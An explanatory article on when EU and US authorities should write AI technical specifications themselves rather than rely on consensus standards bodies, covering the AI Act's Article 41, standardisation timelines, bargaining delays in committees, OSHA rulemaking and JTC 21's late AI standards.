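# When governments should write AI technical rules themselves instead of waiting for consensus bodies

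## What are the two routes from a law to a technical rule?

A technical standard or specification turns a general legal duty into something an engineer can build and test. Laws on product safety, and now on artificial intelligence, usually state a goal, such as a safe machine, an accurate system or an acceptable level of remaining risk. The standard or specification then supplies the test method, the unit of measurement and sometimes the number to reach.

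That document can come from a consensus body, usually a private organisation, in which companies and other interested parties negotiate until no sustained opposition remains. Examples are ISO and IEC internationally, CEN and CENELEC in Europe, and ASTM and UL in the United States. These bodies adopt consensus standards, which are voluntary unless a law gives them force. Alternatively, a public authority can draft or control the text, which makes it a government-written specification, whatever its legal form.

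In both the EU and the United States, consensus bodies write technical rules by default, and the government writes them only as an exception. When to use that exception became a practical question for AI after the EU passed its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and relies heavily on standards. The standards were late, and lawmakers cited the delay as one of their reasons for amending the Act in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

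### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, sets a legal goal without technical detail. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI for biometric identification or hiring and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. These systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

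Suppose a company sells a face-recognition system that searches a database for the person in a camera image. The system can name the wrong person, or it can miss someone who is in the database. A stricter matching threshold reduces the first error but increases the second. Measuring accuracy therefore takes at least two numbers, and somebody has to decide how much of one error to accept in order to reduce the other.

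The size of the database matters too. Suppose the system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and these errors are independent. If the person in the image is not in the database, a search of 100 faces produces a false match about once in 10,000 searches. A search of 100,000 faces produces at least one false match nearly a tenth of the time (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000), even though the seller could truthfully advertise the same error rate in both cases.

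Other articles of the Act narrow the gap a little. Article 9 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission, the EU's executive, must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. But no article fixes a metric or a number, so without a further document the provider picks both and finds out later whether a regulator considers them appropriate.

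There are decent reasons to write a law this way. The same article has to cover both a face search and a program that ranks job applicants, where the concept of a false match doesn't apply. Article 8 also ties all the high-risk requirements to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which changes faster than a legislature can update the law.

Europe has also tried writing technical rules into the law itself. Under what EU lawyers call the Old Approach, legislation contained all the necessary technical and administrative requirements, according to SIQ's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a certification body's summary of the Commission's handbook on product law. Changing a test method therefore meant amending the law. The New Approach of 1985 restricted legislation to essential requirements, which set goals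 without specifying the technical means of meeting them, and left the detail to European standards. EU guidance from MDCG (2021), the coordination group of national device authorities, describes the same division for medical devices. The AI Act applies this model to software that can change after sale, and to requirements that protect fundamental rights as well as physical safety.

### The consensus route in Europe

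The procedure in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) begins when the Commission asks one or more of the three European standardisation organisations (CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI) to draft a standard. The Commission sets the deadline and the content that the standard must cover. It must first consult the organisations and the stakeholder groups that the EU funds, and a committee of member states votes on the request.

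The organisation has one month to accept or refuse. Since an amendment in December 2022, only representatives of the national standards bodies may make that decision or adopt the finished standard. Companies can help write the text but cannot cast the deciding votes.

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, then drafts the standards for the AI Act. The regulation requires standards to be "market-driven", to take the public interest into account and to rest on consensus. It also obliges the standards organisations to encourage participation by small firms, consumer groups and environmental and social organisations. During drafting, national standards bodies may not take any action that could prejudice the work. A country whose experts find the European committee too slow therefore has little room to write its own standard in the meantime.

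A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards organisation has adopted at the Commission's request to support an EU law of this kind. The Commission and the standards organisations assess whether the drafted text complies with the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it "without delay" in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard doesn't fully meet those requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to publish, restrict, keep or withdraw the reference.

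The Commission decides what standard to request and whether the result is good enough, but it does not write the standard itself. If the result falls short, the Commission can withhold the citation and ask for a revision.

Citation creates a presumption of conformity, so the law assumes that a product meeting the cited standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For the face-recognition company, the harmonised standard on accuracy would be a JTC 21 document that might define which error rates to measure, on what test data, and how to report them against database size. It might also set a maximum error rate or leave the company to choose one and defend it. Either would be lawful, because the EU's definition of a technical specification includes levels of performance as well as test methods. A company that followed the document would not have to argue from first principles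 that its accuracy was appropriate, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why.

Following the standard is voluntary, but providers of some systems need an outside check if they don't. Article 43, in Osborne Clarke's text, covers conformity assessment, the check that a provider must complete before it sells a high-risk system. A provider of a biometric system that has applied harmonised standards may do the check itself. One that has not applied them, or has applied them only in part, must go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. (If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.) The outside check is also compulsory when there is no standard or common specification to apply. Providers in the other listed high-risk areas, such as hiring, assess their own systems in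 any case, so the main thing they gain from following a standard is the presumption of conformity.

### Article 41: when the Commission may write the rule

The European Commission's *Article 41* sets out the AI Act's exception, under which the Commission may adopt its own technical specifications, called common specifications, normally when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The annotated copy of *Article 41* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date and includes the Act's definition of a common specification as a set of technical specifications "providing means to comply with certain requirements". The Act takes the meaning of "technical specification" from the 2012 regulation, which also uses the term to define a standard. In principle, then, a common specification on accuracy could match the JTC 21 document word for word, though a different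 body would write it by a different procedure.

Two conditions must hold together before the Commission can start. The first is that it has already requested a harmonised standard and that the request has failed in one of four ways:

- no European standardisation organisation accepted it;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
- the standards insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns;
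- the standards do not comply with the request.

The second condition is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the relevant requirements, and that none is expected "within a reasonable period". The Act does not define a reasonable period. A committee that misses its deadline but credibly promises a text in a few months may therefore prevent the Commission from writing its own rules, though the credibility of that promise is a matter of judgement.

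The Commission sets the deadline in its own request, subject to the member states' vote, so it has some influence over how soon it can adopt common specifications. A missed deadline does not oblige it to do anything, because the article provides only that the Commission "may" adopt them.

If the Commission does want to act, it informs the standing committee of member states under the 2012 regulation, before preparing a draft, that it considers the conditions met. While drafting, it consults the advisory forum, a stakeholder panel that the Act sets up. A committee of member states then votes on the draft under the examination procedure. The result is an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law, so Parliament does not have to pass a new one.

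A common specification carries the same presumption of conformity as a cited harmonised standard, and it gives the face-recognition company the same option of self-assessment. Departing from it is slightly harder, because the provider must "duly justify" that its own technical solution meets the Act's requirements to at least an equivalent level. For example, if the specification capped the rate of false matches per search, the company could instead have a human review every match, but it would have to show that this protects people as well as the cap would. A provider that departs from a harmonised standard must document under Article 17 the other means by which it ensures compliance, but the Act does not expressly require a comparison with the standard. The implementing act is therefore "binding" in the sense that it has legal effect, but it leaves companies another way to comply.

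A member state that finds a common specification inadequate can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission may amend the text. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal the specification or the overlapping parts. If JTC 21 delivered its accuracy standard two years late and the Commission cited it, the Commission would have to repeal its own version even if that version had worked well. Lawmakers clearly meant the government's text as a stopgap, so a company deciding whether to redesign its testing around a common specification has to consider that it may be repealed.

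Besides high-risk systems, Article 41 covers the obligations in Chapter V of the Act for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These models include the large language models behind chatbots and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Here too, the Commission must first request a harmonised standard for those obligations, and it can write its own specification only after one of the four failures. The quickest failure would be a refusal, which the standards organisations must give within a month.

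The wider procedure may soon change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, lists the problems behind the proposal, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, especially software. According to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is unfinished, and clarify common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure". The consensus body would still write the technical rules by default. Parliament and the member states have yet to examine the proposal.

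### The American default

The United States has a similar default with far less procedure. Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, except where that would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". Circular A-119, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), applies the rule across the executive branch.

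The statute codified a policy already in the Circular. According to the revised edition (OMB, 2016), the policy aims to draw on private-sector expertise and to minimise reliance on "government-unique standards" where an existing standard would meet the government's objective. The statute also directs agencies to consult the consensus bodies and take part in their work when this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget.

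Suppose a federal agency wants to buy the face-recognition system and needs to state how accurate it must be. If a consensus body has already published a suitable test method, the agency should write that method into the contract. If the only available standard doesn't account for database size, the agency could conclude that using it is impractical and draft its own requirement. The head of the agency would then have to send OMB an explanation, and OMB reports to Congress each year. A federal procurement rule, *Order of precedence for requirements documents*, routes such explanations through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory.

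This exception is easier to use than Article 41, at least on paper. The agency itself judges what is impractical. It doesn't first have to ask a consensus body for a standard and have the request fail, and no outside committee votes on its decision. The check on the agency is that it must explain its decision. Under Article 41, the Commission must satisfy conditions and win a vote before it can adopt anything.

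### Guidance and codes of practice

Two other kinds of document fall between a consensus standard and a government-written specification with legal effect. Guidance is an authority's non-binding explanation of how it interprets the law. A code of practice is a detailed set of commitments that companies may sign to show how they meet a legal duty. The table compares them with the two formal European instruments.

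| Document | Who writes the text | If a provider follows it | If a provider departs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | A consensus body, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity, once cited | Documents its other means of compliance |
| Common specification | The Commission, with a member-state vote | Presumption of conformity | Must justify an equivalent solution |
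| Guidance | The authority | No presumption, but some idea of how the authority will judge | No formal consequence |
| Code of practice | Typically experts and companies, with an authority organising the work | Can point to the code as evidence | Shows compliance some other way |

The Commission writes guidance as well as common specifications. Guidance has much less legal force, but companies still treat it as necessary reading. The British accountancy body ICAEW (2022) describes the Commission's Blue Guide as "not legally binding but ... key to interpreting and understanding EU product rules". The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have given guidance a larger role, because the start of the high-risk rules would have depended on a Commission decision that measures to support compliance were available. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, lists guidelines among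 those measures, along with harmonised standards and common specifications. For the face-recognition company, guidance might explain that the Commission expects "appropriate" accuracy to account for database size, perhaps with worked examples. The company could rely on this guidance when planning its tests, but following it would not give the company a presumption of conformity.

A code of practice applies only to the companies that sign it. A code on accuracy would commit them to measuring certain error rates, publishing the results and retesting after each major update. A company that didn't sign would still have the legal duty and would have to prove compliance in its own way. The AI Act, though, provides for codes of practice on general-purpose models and on the detection and labelling of AI-generated content, not on the accuracy of high-risk systems such as face recognition.

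## How long does each route take, and why?

European harmonised standards take about six years on average. US workplace safety rules, which a government agency writes, took an average of nearly eight years in the three decades to 2010. We can't tell from these averages which route is faster, because they cover different stages of work on very different documents. Consensus bodies slow down when companies hold out for rival texts, while agencies are delayed by evidence-gathering, changes of priority and the threat of court challenges.

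### From request to citation in Europe

In October 2026 the Commission estimated that its proposed reform would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness. The six-year figure matches the Commission's evaluation of the 2012 regulation, which found an average of 6.1 years in 2024. That period runs from when the Commission starts preparing its request to when the Official Journal cites the finished standard. The steps below come from the Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), slides that the Commission presented to national officials.

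| Step | Average in 2024 | Before the 2012 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission prepares and adopts the request | 1.7 years | 0.8 to 1 year |
| The standards organisations accept it | 0.1 years | 0.4 years |
| They draft the standard | 3.1 years | 2.9 to 5 years |
| They submit it to the Commission | 0.3 years | 5.4 years |
| The Commission cites it | 0.9 years | Not available |
| Total | 6.1 years | 9.5 to 11.8 years |

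Drafting takes only half of the total time. The process is faster than it used to be, mostly because the standards organisations now take about three months to submit a standard once it is drafted, down from more than five years. The Commission's first step has become slower, though.

The time taken to prepare a request also delays common specifications, because Article 41 of the AI Act requires the Commission to request a standard first. If a request on accuracy took the average 1.7 years to prepare and the standards organisations refused it within the month they have to respond, almost two years would pass before the Commission could start drafting. Common specifications therefore can't be a quick fallback unless the Commission also prepares its requests faster.

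CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* (2026) makes a similar complaint in reply to claims in the European Parliament that a standard takes eight years on average. It accepts the figure of 6.1 years but attributes about half of that to Commission procedures. It also reports that a harmonised standard takes 3.1 years to draft if it starts in Europe and 4.4 if it builds on an ISO or IEC text. If the other steps take the same time, one based on an international text would take about 7.4 years in total, so the eight-year claim isn't absurd for these standards.

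European standards that don't support a law are quicker to draft, at 2.6 years for texts that originate in Europe and 2.7 for those based on international work. CEN and CENELEC attribute the difference to the extra checks for harmonised standards, in which consultants review the drafts and send them back for changes. This is probably part of the explanation, but the two organisations have an interest in giving it. Companies may also argue harder over a standard that decides how they show compliance with a law. The checks can't explain the two and a half years that a committee needs even when the Commission plays no part.

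CEN and CENELEC are also introducing lighter consensus documents for emerging fields, where a full standard may take too long. Under the current rules, these documents give no presumption of conformity.

### Rivals who hold out for their own text

Long drafting times are neither new nor limited to Europe. The IEC reported a mean development time of 87 months in 1991. By 1999 it was announcing as progress that a fifth of its standards had taken less than three years. Some of this time goes to technical work that any author would have to do, and some goes to bargaining, a source of delay that economists have studied.

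*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models a standards committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts everyone and the first side to give up loses. Two companies each propose a draft, and each knows the quality of only its own. They can't merge the drafts or pay each other to give way, so the contest ends only when one concedes.

Both companies prefer either draft to no standard, and both gain more from a better one. But the winner's share of the value, W, is larger than the loser's share, L. For example, the winner may already make products that fit the draft, or may own patents on the method. Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as v = (W − L)/L.

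A company that waits a little longer delays its own benefits, but its rival may concede in the meantime. The company's payoff depends on the quality of its own draft if it wins and on the quality of its rival's if it concedes. A company with a strong draft therefore holds out longer than one with a weak draft. The committee ends up with the better draft, but only after a delay.

The model also gives the length of that delay. A company with a draft of quality q concedes at time

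t(q) = (v/r) × ln(μ / K(q)),

where r is the annual discount rate, μ is the average quality of drafts, and K(q) is the part of that average contributed by drafts of quality q or higher. Doubling the vested interest doubles every waiting time.

Suppose two makers of face-recognition systems propose rival methods for measuring false matches. Each method's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the winner gets one and a half times as much as the loser (v = 0.5), and both makers discount the future at 10% a year. The formula then becomes t(q) = −5 ln(1 − q²), in years.

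If the drafts score 0.3 and 0.9, the company with the weaker one gives up in less than six months. If they score 0.8 and 0.9, it holds out for just over five years. The committee spends far more time on the second choice, although picking the better draft matters much less there. Discounted over those five years, the 0.9 draft is worth only 0.54 today. The two companies together would have done much better by adopting the 0.8 draft on the first day.

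Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral party that knows nothing about the quality of the drafts. It can only wait for a while and, if neither side has conceded, toss a coin to choose between the drafts. The next table shows the results of their formulas for the same example, with moderate and strong vested interest. The values are averages over all possible pairs of drafts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect standard adopted today.

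| | Winner gets 1.5 times the loser's share | Winner gets 3 times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an immediate coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value if the companies hold out to the end | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Average delay if they do | 14 months | 4.5 years |
| Best time for the neutral party to step in | After 17 months | After 10 months |
| Value if it steps in then | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The neutral party hardly improves on the ordinary committee when vested interest is moderate. When vested interest is strong, the committee does worse than an immediate coin toss, and stepping in after ten months works better than either. The short wait helps because the owners of the weakest drafts concede early, which removes those drafts.

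In Farrell and Simcoe's account, the neutral party could in practice be a government agency that must choose by a certain date but will accept an industry consensus if one arrives in time. The idea behind common specifications is similar. If the companies expect the agency to step in later than the best moment, some that would have conceded hold out for the coin toss instead, so a late deadline slows the bargaining.

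The neutral party also has an easier job than the Commission would, because it picks one of two drafts that experts have already written. In the example with moderate vested interest, the drafts still in contention after 17 months have an average quality of 0.75. A government that starts again has to reach that level to do as well, and its drafting takes additional time. The model therefore supports choosing between the committee's texts more clearly than replacing them.

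The model also has limits when applied to safety. It rules out compromise, although committees often split the difference or allow options, and to that extent it overstates delay. But it assumes that every company would rather have either standard than none. A company whose product would fail both proposed tests may prefer no standard, in which case it loses nothing by waiting. The model also includes only the participants' payoffs, so it leaves out harm to others while the committee argues.

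### Delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) provides evidence that vested interest slows real committees. It analyzes the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet. The IETF was a convenient subject because it publishes its drafts and email discussions, and because its membership changed quickly. The share of participants from private companies rose from roughly half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

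A committee may be slow because it has a harder technical problem or a disorganised chair, rather than because its members are fighting. To separate the effect of conflict from these other causes, Simcoe compared the IETF's formal standards with its informational and experimental documents. The same working groups publish both kinds, and both go through the same review, but the informational and experimental documents don't receive the IETF's endorsement. Companies have much less reason to block them because nobody has to follow them.

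Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Drafts that became standards took 774 days on average, while those published without endorsement took 595. Simcoe tested whether this gap widened with commercial conflict, measured by the share of email addresses on each group's mailing list that belonged to companies, which Simcoe called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

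Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation in the committees added 7.8 days to the time needed for a standard, relative to the comparison documents. Participation grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight extra months for a typical standard. As the private-sector share rose from 60% to 100%, delays for standards increased steadily, while delays for the comparison documents barely changed.

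Comparing documents only within the same working group reduces the estimated effect to 5.4 days per point. Accounting for authors who move controversial drafts off the standards track raises it to 12.3 days, though with much more uncertainty. Also consistent with the explanation, the effect was largest for standards close to applications, where companies were building new products, and smaller for the long-established protocols that route data.

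Companies may not be the only source of delay. Proposals with academic or non-profit authors had a gap about five months wider than proposals from companies alone. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade. A large company can give way in one committee in return for support in another, which isn't possible for a university researcher who works on a single standard. Adding independent experts to a committee may therefore improve the text but slow agreement.

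Simcoe also used a model that differs from the war of attrition in that the technology improves during the discussion and participants can make concessions. In this model, some delay is worthwhile because it produces a better standard. Waiting becomes wasteful when companies have conflicting interests and lose a lot by conceding. An average duration can't separate useful delay from wasteful delay, but Simcoe's comparison comes closer because it isolates the delay that grows with commercial conflict.

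The IETF is probably a favourable case for the consensus route. It requires only "rough consensus", which a working group's chair can declare over a minority's objections, and its standards still took more than two years. Its standards also deal with compatibility, where everyone gains something from agreement. An AI standard that sets a maximum error rate could exclude some products from the market, so their makers would have a stronger motive to delay it.

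### Finished standards that do not count

In Europe, a finished standard gives companies no presumption of conformity until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Before then, the face-recognition company could use a finished accuracy standard only as engineering advice.

At times, many standards have been in this position. The European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard* records that around September 2017 its database listed 596 harmonised standards, from all sectors, that the standards organisations had submitted and the Commission had not cited. In March 2026, the employers' federation BusinessEurope told a hearing that citation backlogs were still delaying implementation and raising costs, according to *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a summary by the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups.

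Both the standards bodies and the Commission contribute to the delay. The Council of the EU slides mention both recurrent quality problems in the standards and controls that the Commission added after court rulings. Stricter checks reject more bad standards but also delay more good ones. Citation has since become somewhat faster, taking 0.7 years in 2026, down from 0.9 in 2024, according to CEN and CENELEC.

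A backlog of uncited standards is especially serious for construction products. Following a harmonised standard is normally voluntary, but for these products EU law makes the cited version compulsory. A manufacturer of cement or windows therefore has to declare its product's performance under that version, even when the industry has agreed on a better one that hasn't been cited. In response, the latest construction products regulation allows the Commission to adopt the technical specifications itself, through implementing acts, when the standards route fails.

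With that power, the Commission doesn't have to wait for a standards committee, but it must still assess whether a text is good enough. If standards are backlogged because officials lack the time or expertise to check them, the same officials may struggle to write their own. The power helps most when the committee is the main cause of delay.

### Workplace safety rules in the United States

The best-documented case of slow government rule-writing is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets binding rules on workplace hazards. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the congressional audit office, GAO, found that from 1981 to 2010 OSHA took between 15 months and 19 years to develop and issue a rule, and more than seven years on average. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, that the average was seven years and nine months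 and that over a quarter of the rules had taken more than ten years.

The study covered 58 rules, according to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*, a law firm's account of the same hearing. OSHA issued 47 of them in the 1980s and 1990s and only 11 afterwards. GAO counted only new standards and substantive updates that OSHA had classed as significant and had finished by 2010. The average therefore excludes routine changes, which would lower it, and unfinished rules, which would probably raise it. The European average of 6.1 years is not limited to significant standards, so the two averages are a poor basis for comparing the routes.

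Experts and officials told GAO that OSHA took so long because it had to meet a growing number of procedural requirements and moved staff from one rule to another as priorities changed. These reasons have little to do with consensus. The 19-year case was a rule on scaffolding, which OSHA finished in 1996. GAO's director Revae Moran said that the agency sometimes starts a rule and then puts it aside for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). Nobody was therefore working on the rule for much of the delay.

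Courts also hold OSHA to an unusually demanding standard. According to the trade publication BuildingGreen, the agency must support each rule with "substantial evidence in the record considered as a whole", while other agencies need only avoid rules that are "arbitrary and capricious". OSHA gathers much of its evidence by visiting worksites, which takes time. GAO also found that OSHA did not consistently use the expertise of NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational safety research.

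Companies that oppose a rule can use this standard of review against it. Insurance Journal lists pressure and litigation from business groups among the causes of delay. Vested interests therefore affect the government route too, but through the courts, where opponents have no vote on the text and must find a weakness in the evidence. An agency that expects a lawsuit will spend longer on its case before publishing. David Sarvadi, a lawyer for the US Chamber of Commerce, gave a different explanation for the delay, saying that OSHA often sought industry's advice only after assessing the risk and should talk to people before it starts writing.

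The delays left workers at risk. After a series of dust explosions, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents recommended that OSHA write a rule on combustible dust. Two years later, with still no rule, a sugar dust explosion at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, killed 14 workers. Nobody can be sure that a rule would have prevented it. The Senate HELP Committee heard that OSHA still had no rule almost six years after the recommendation. The average duration of a rulemaking doesn't measure the harm done during a delay, which depends on how dangerous the unregulated activity is and may grow every year for a fast-spreading technology.

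OSHA is unusually slow, however. It takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard, and two to five times as long as other federal rule-making agencies, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a trade-press report of the hearing. OSHA averages seven years and nine months, which implies about five years for the Environmental Protection Agency and roughly one and a half to four years for the others. These agencies all work under the same constitution and the same general law on rule-making, which suggests that much of OSHA's slowness comes from its own statute and management.

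The faster agencies' timelines overlap with the two and a half to three years that a European committee needs for drafting. A government that wants to write AI rules quickly should therefore consider the legal tests it sets for itself. If Congress or the EU required OSHA's level of evidence for every AI test method, the government route could easily be slower. It could be faster with a lighter standard of review and low staff turnover.

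Some remedies that experts suggested to GAO would combine the two routes. One was to let OSHA revise a group of outdated health standards together, using industry consensus standards as the supporting evidence, instead of analysing each hazard separately. This would have required a change in the law. OSHA already had a shortcut for urgent hazards, the power to issue temporary standards, but at the time of the study it had not used it since 1983.

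### What a deadline changes

The GAO study's remedies also included statutory deadlines, according to BuildingGreen. These could plausibly help for two reasons. OSHA left the scaffold rule aside for years partly because other work seemed more pressing, and a legal deadline gives an agency a reason to assign staff to a rule. In the war-of-attrition model, companies also have less to gain from holding out if someone else will soon decide.

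A deadline speeds up a committee only if missing it has consequences. A European committee that misses the Commission's deadline faces only the possibility of a common specification. If the companies on the committee don't expect one, the deadline has little influence on them. A published government draft makes the threat more credible, because the companies can see what they will have to comply with if they fail to agree.

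In Reese's Law, for example, Congress ordered the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to issue a safety standard for button batteries by a fixed date. These small round cells can cause fatal internal burns if a child swallows one. The agency judged the existing voluntary standards inadequate and published its own draft. UL then revised its standard for products that contain these batteries, with stricter requirements for keeping the battery compartment closed. The agency adopted the revised UL standard as the binding rule instead of its own draft.

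The government draft was useful even though it never became law. It showed the consensus body where the old standard fell short and what the alternative would be. People who knew the products still wrote the final text, and manufacturers got a single standard to follow. This is close to the arrangement Farrell and Simcoe describe, in which an agency is ready to decide but defers to a consensus that arrives in time.

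By contrast, the same agency's work on table saws had no statutory deadline and produced no final rule. It began with a petition from the inventors of a saw that detects contact with skin and stops the blade almost at once. They asked the agency to require this kind of protection on all table saws. Other manufacturers objected to the cost and to a rule that would make them depend on the inventors' patents. The agency published proposals and collected injury data.

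The deadline explains only part of the difference. A more secure battery compartment is cheap, and no single company stood to profit from it. The table-saw rule would have moved a great deal of money from some manufacturers to another, which in the model's terms is a very high v. For button batteries, Congress also exempted the agency from some of the cost-benefit findings it must normally make before issuing a safety standard. A deadline for table saws without that exemption might have produced a rule sooner, or only a rule that a court could more easily strike down.

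## Why did the European Commission not write the AI Act's technical rules when the standards ran late?

Commission officials told EU lawmakers in October 2025 that they had too little time and too few resources to write the rules themselves. They kept pressing the standards committee to finish and considered non-binding guidance to fill the gaps. The argument about time was reasonable while the duties that the standards were supposed to support were due to start in August 2026. It became much weaker five weeks after the officials made it, when the Commission proposed postponing those duties.

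### A deadline shorter than the average

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that date, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The request allowed less than two years for several standards, although a single harmonised standard takes 3.1 years to draft on average. At the usual speed, the committee would have finished in mid-2026 and the Commission would have cited the standards in the second half of 2027. Parliament and the member states were still changing the Act when work on the standards began, and the final text appeared in July 2024, nine months before the standards were due.

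The JTC 21 secretariat gave national officials other reasons for the delay in September 2025, in the slides that make up the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. A blog post by adamleonsmith adds that the Act requires standards on subjects with no existing state of the art. The Commission would have faced that last problem too if it had drafted the rules.

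JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). This probably didn't delay the committee, since harmonised standards that build on international texts take over a year longer to draft.

The delay became public in spring 2025, when *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, Euronews) reported that CEN and CENELEC expected work scheduled for August 2025 to continue into 2026. At about the same time, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) warned of delays but still expected drafts to enter public consultation over the summer. By September, the secretariat's slides projected the first mature drafts for the last quarter of 2025 and the first finished standards for the second half of 2026.

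In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with an amended version. The research service gives the new deadline as August 2025, which the committee also missed, while the secretariat's slides give August 2026. The earlier date seems more likely, since CEN and CENELEC were themselves working to August 2025 that spring. If it is right, the Commission set a deadline that the standards organisations had already said they couldn't meet. The date matters because a missed deadline is one of the failures that allow the Commission to use Article 41. With the August 2025 deadline, the Commission could have cited such a failure from autumn 2025, a year earlier than with the August 2026 one.

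### What the Commission's reviewers found

The Commission already knew that the drafts had problems besides lateness. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from its digital department and its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the drafts. The Commission described the review a year later in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

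The reviewers worked from a checklist that the Commission and the standards organisations use for all harmonised standards. A draft must be consistent with EU law and must not interpret it. It must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements must concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

Suppose a draft required the face-recognition company to measure accuracy "on suitable data". Two honest testers could choose different photographs and database sizes, and the same system might pass one test and fail the other. The draft would only reword the Act's "appropriate", so the company would be no better off than with the law alone.

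The officials found faults in the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and in how they related to one another. The Commission's reply doesn't match these faults to particular drafts, but the last kind could arise where several drafts cover the same problem. For example, a face-recognition system may make more errors for one ethnic group because its training images contain too few people from that group. The drafts on datasets, bias and risk management all cover this problem, and a company can't follow all three if their instructions conflict. JTC 21 has since begun an overview document, at the Commission's request, to explain how the standards fit together, according to BSI, the British standards body.

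The Commission also considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The standard, published in 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The Commission judged it unsuitable because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for.

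ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a false match leads to a wrongful arrest, the ISO definition would let the company treat the arrest as a threat to its reputation and weigh it against its commercial goals. Under the Act, the harm to the person arrested counts whether or not the company suffers. A company could therefore run an excellent ISO management system and still neglect what Article 17 is meant to protect.

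The review suggests that some of the delay was useful. If the Commission had accepted the February 2025 drafts, companies could have gained a presumption of conformity by passing vague tests. But the review also warned the Commission, 18 months before the high-risk duties were due to start, that it might need an alternative.

### A small group for the most delayed drafts

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures at their meeting on 14–16 October 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee's working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry, when anyone interested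 can comment through a national standards body.

The package also allowed a European standard to skip the formal vote of the national members, which normally follows the public enquiry, if the enquiry is positive. CEN and CENELEC can then publish the standard straight away, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

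Several committee members protested that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken the "core principle of consensus" and could seriously harm standardisation, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS. The small group took over the fast-tracked drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects that CMS says the committee was finding hardest to agree on.

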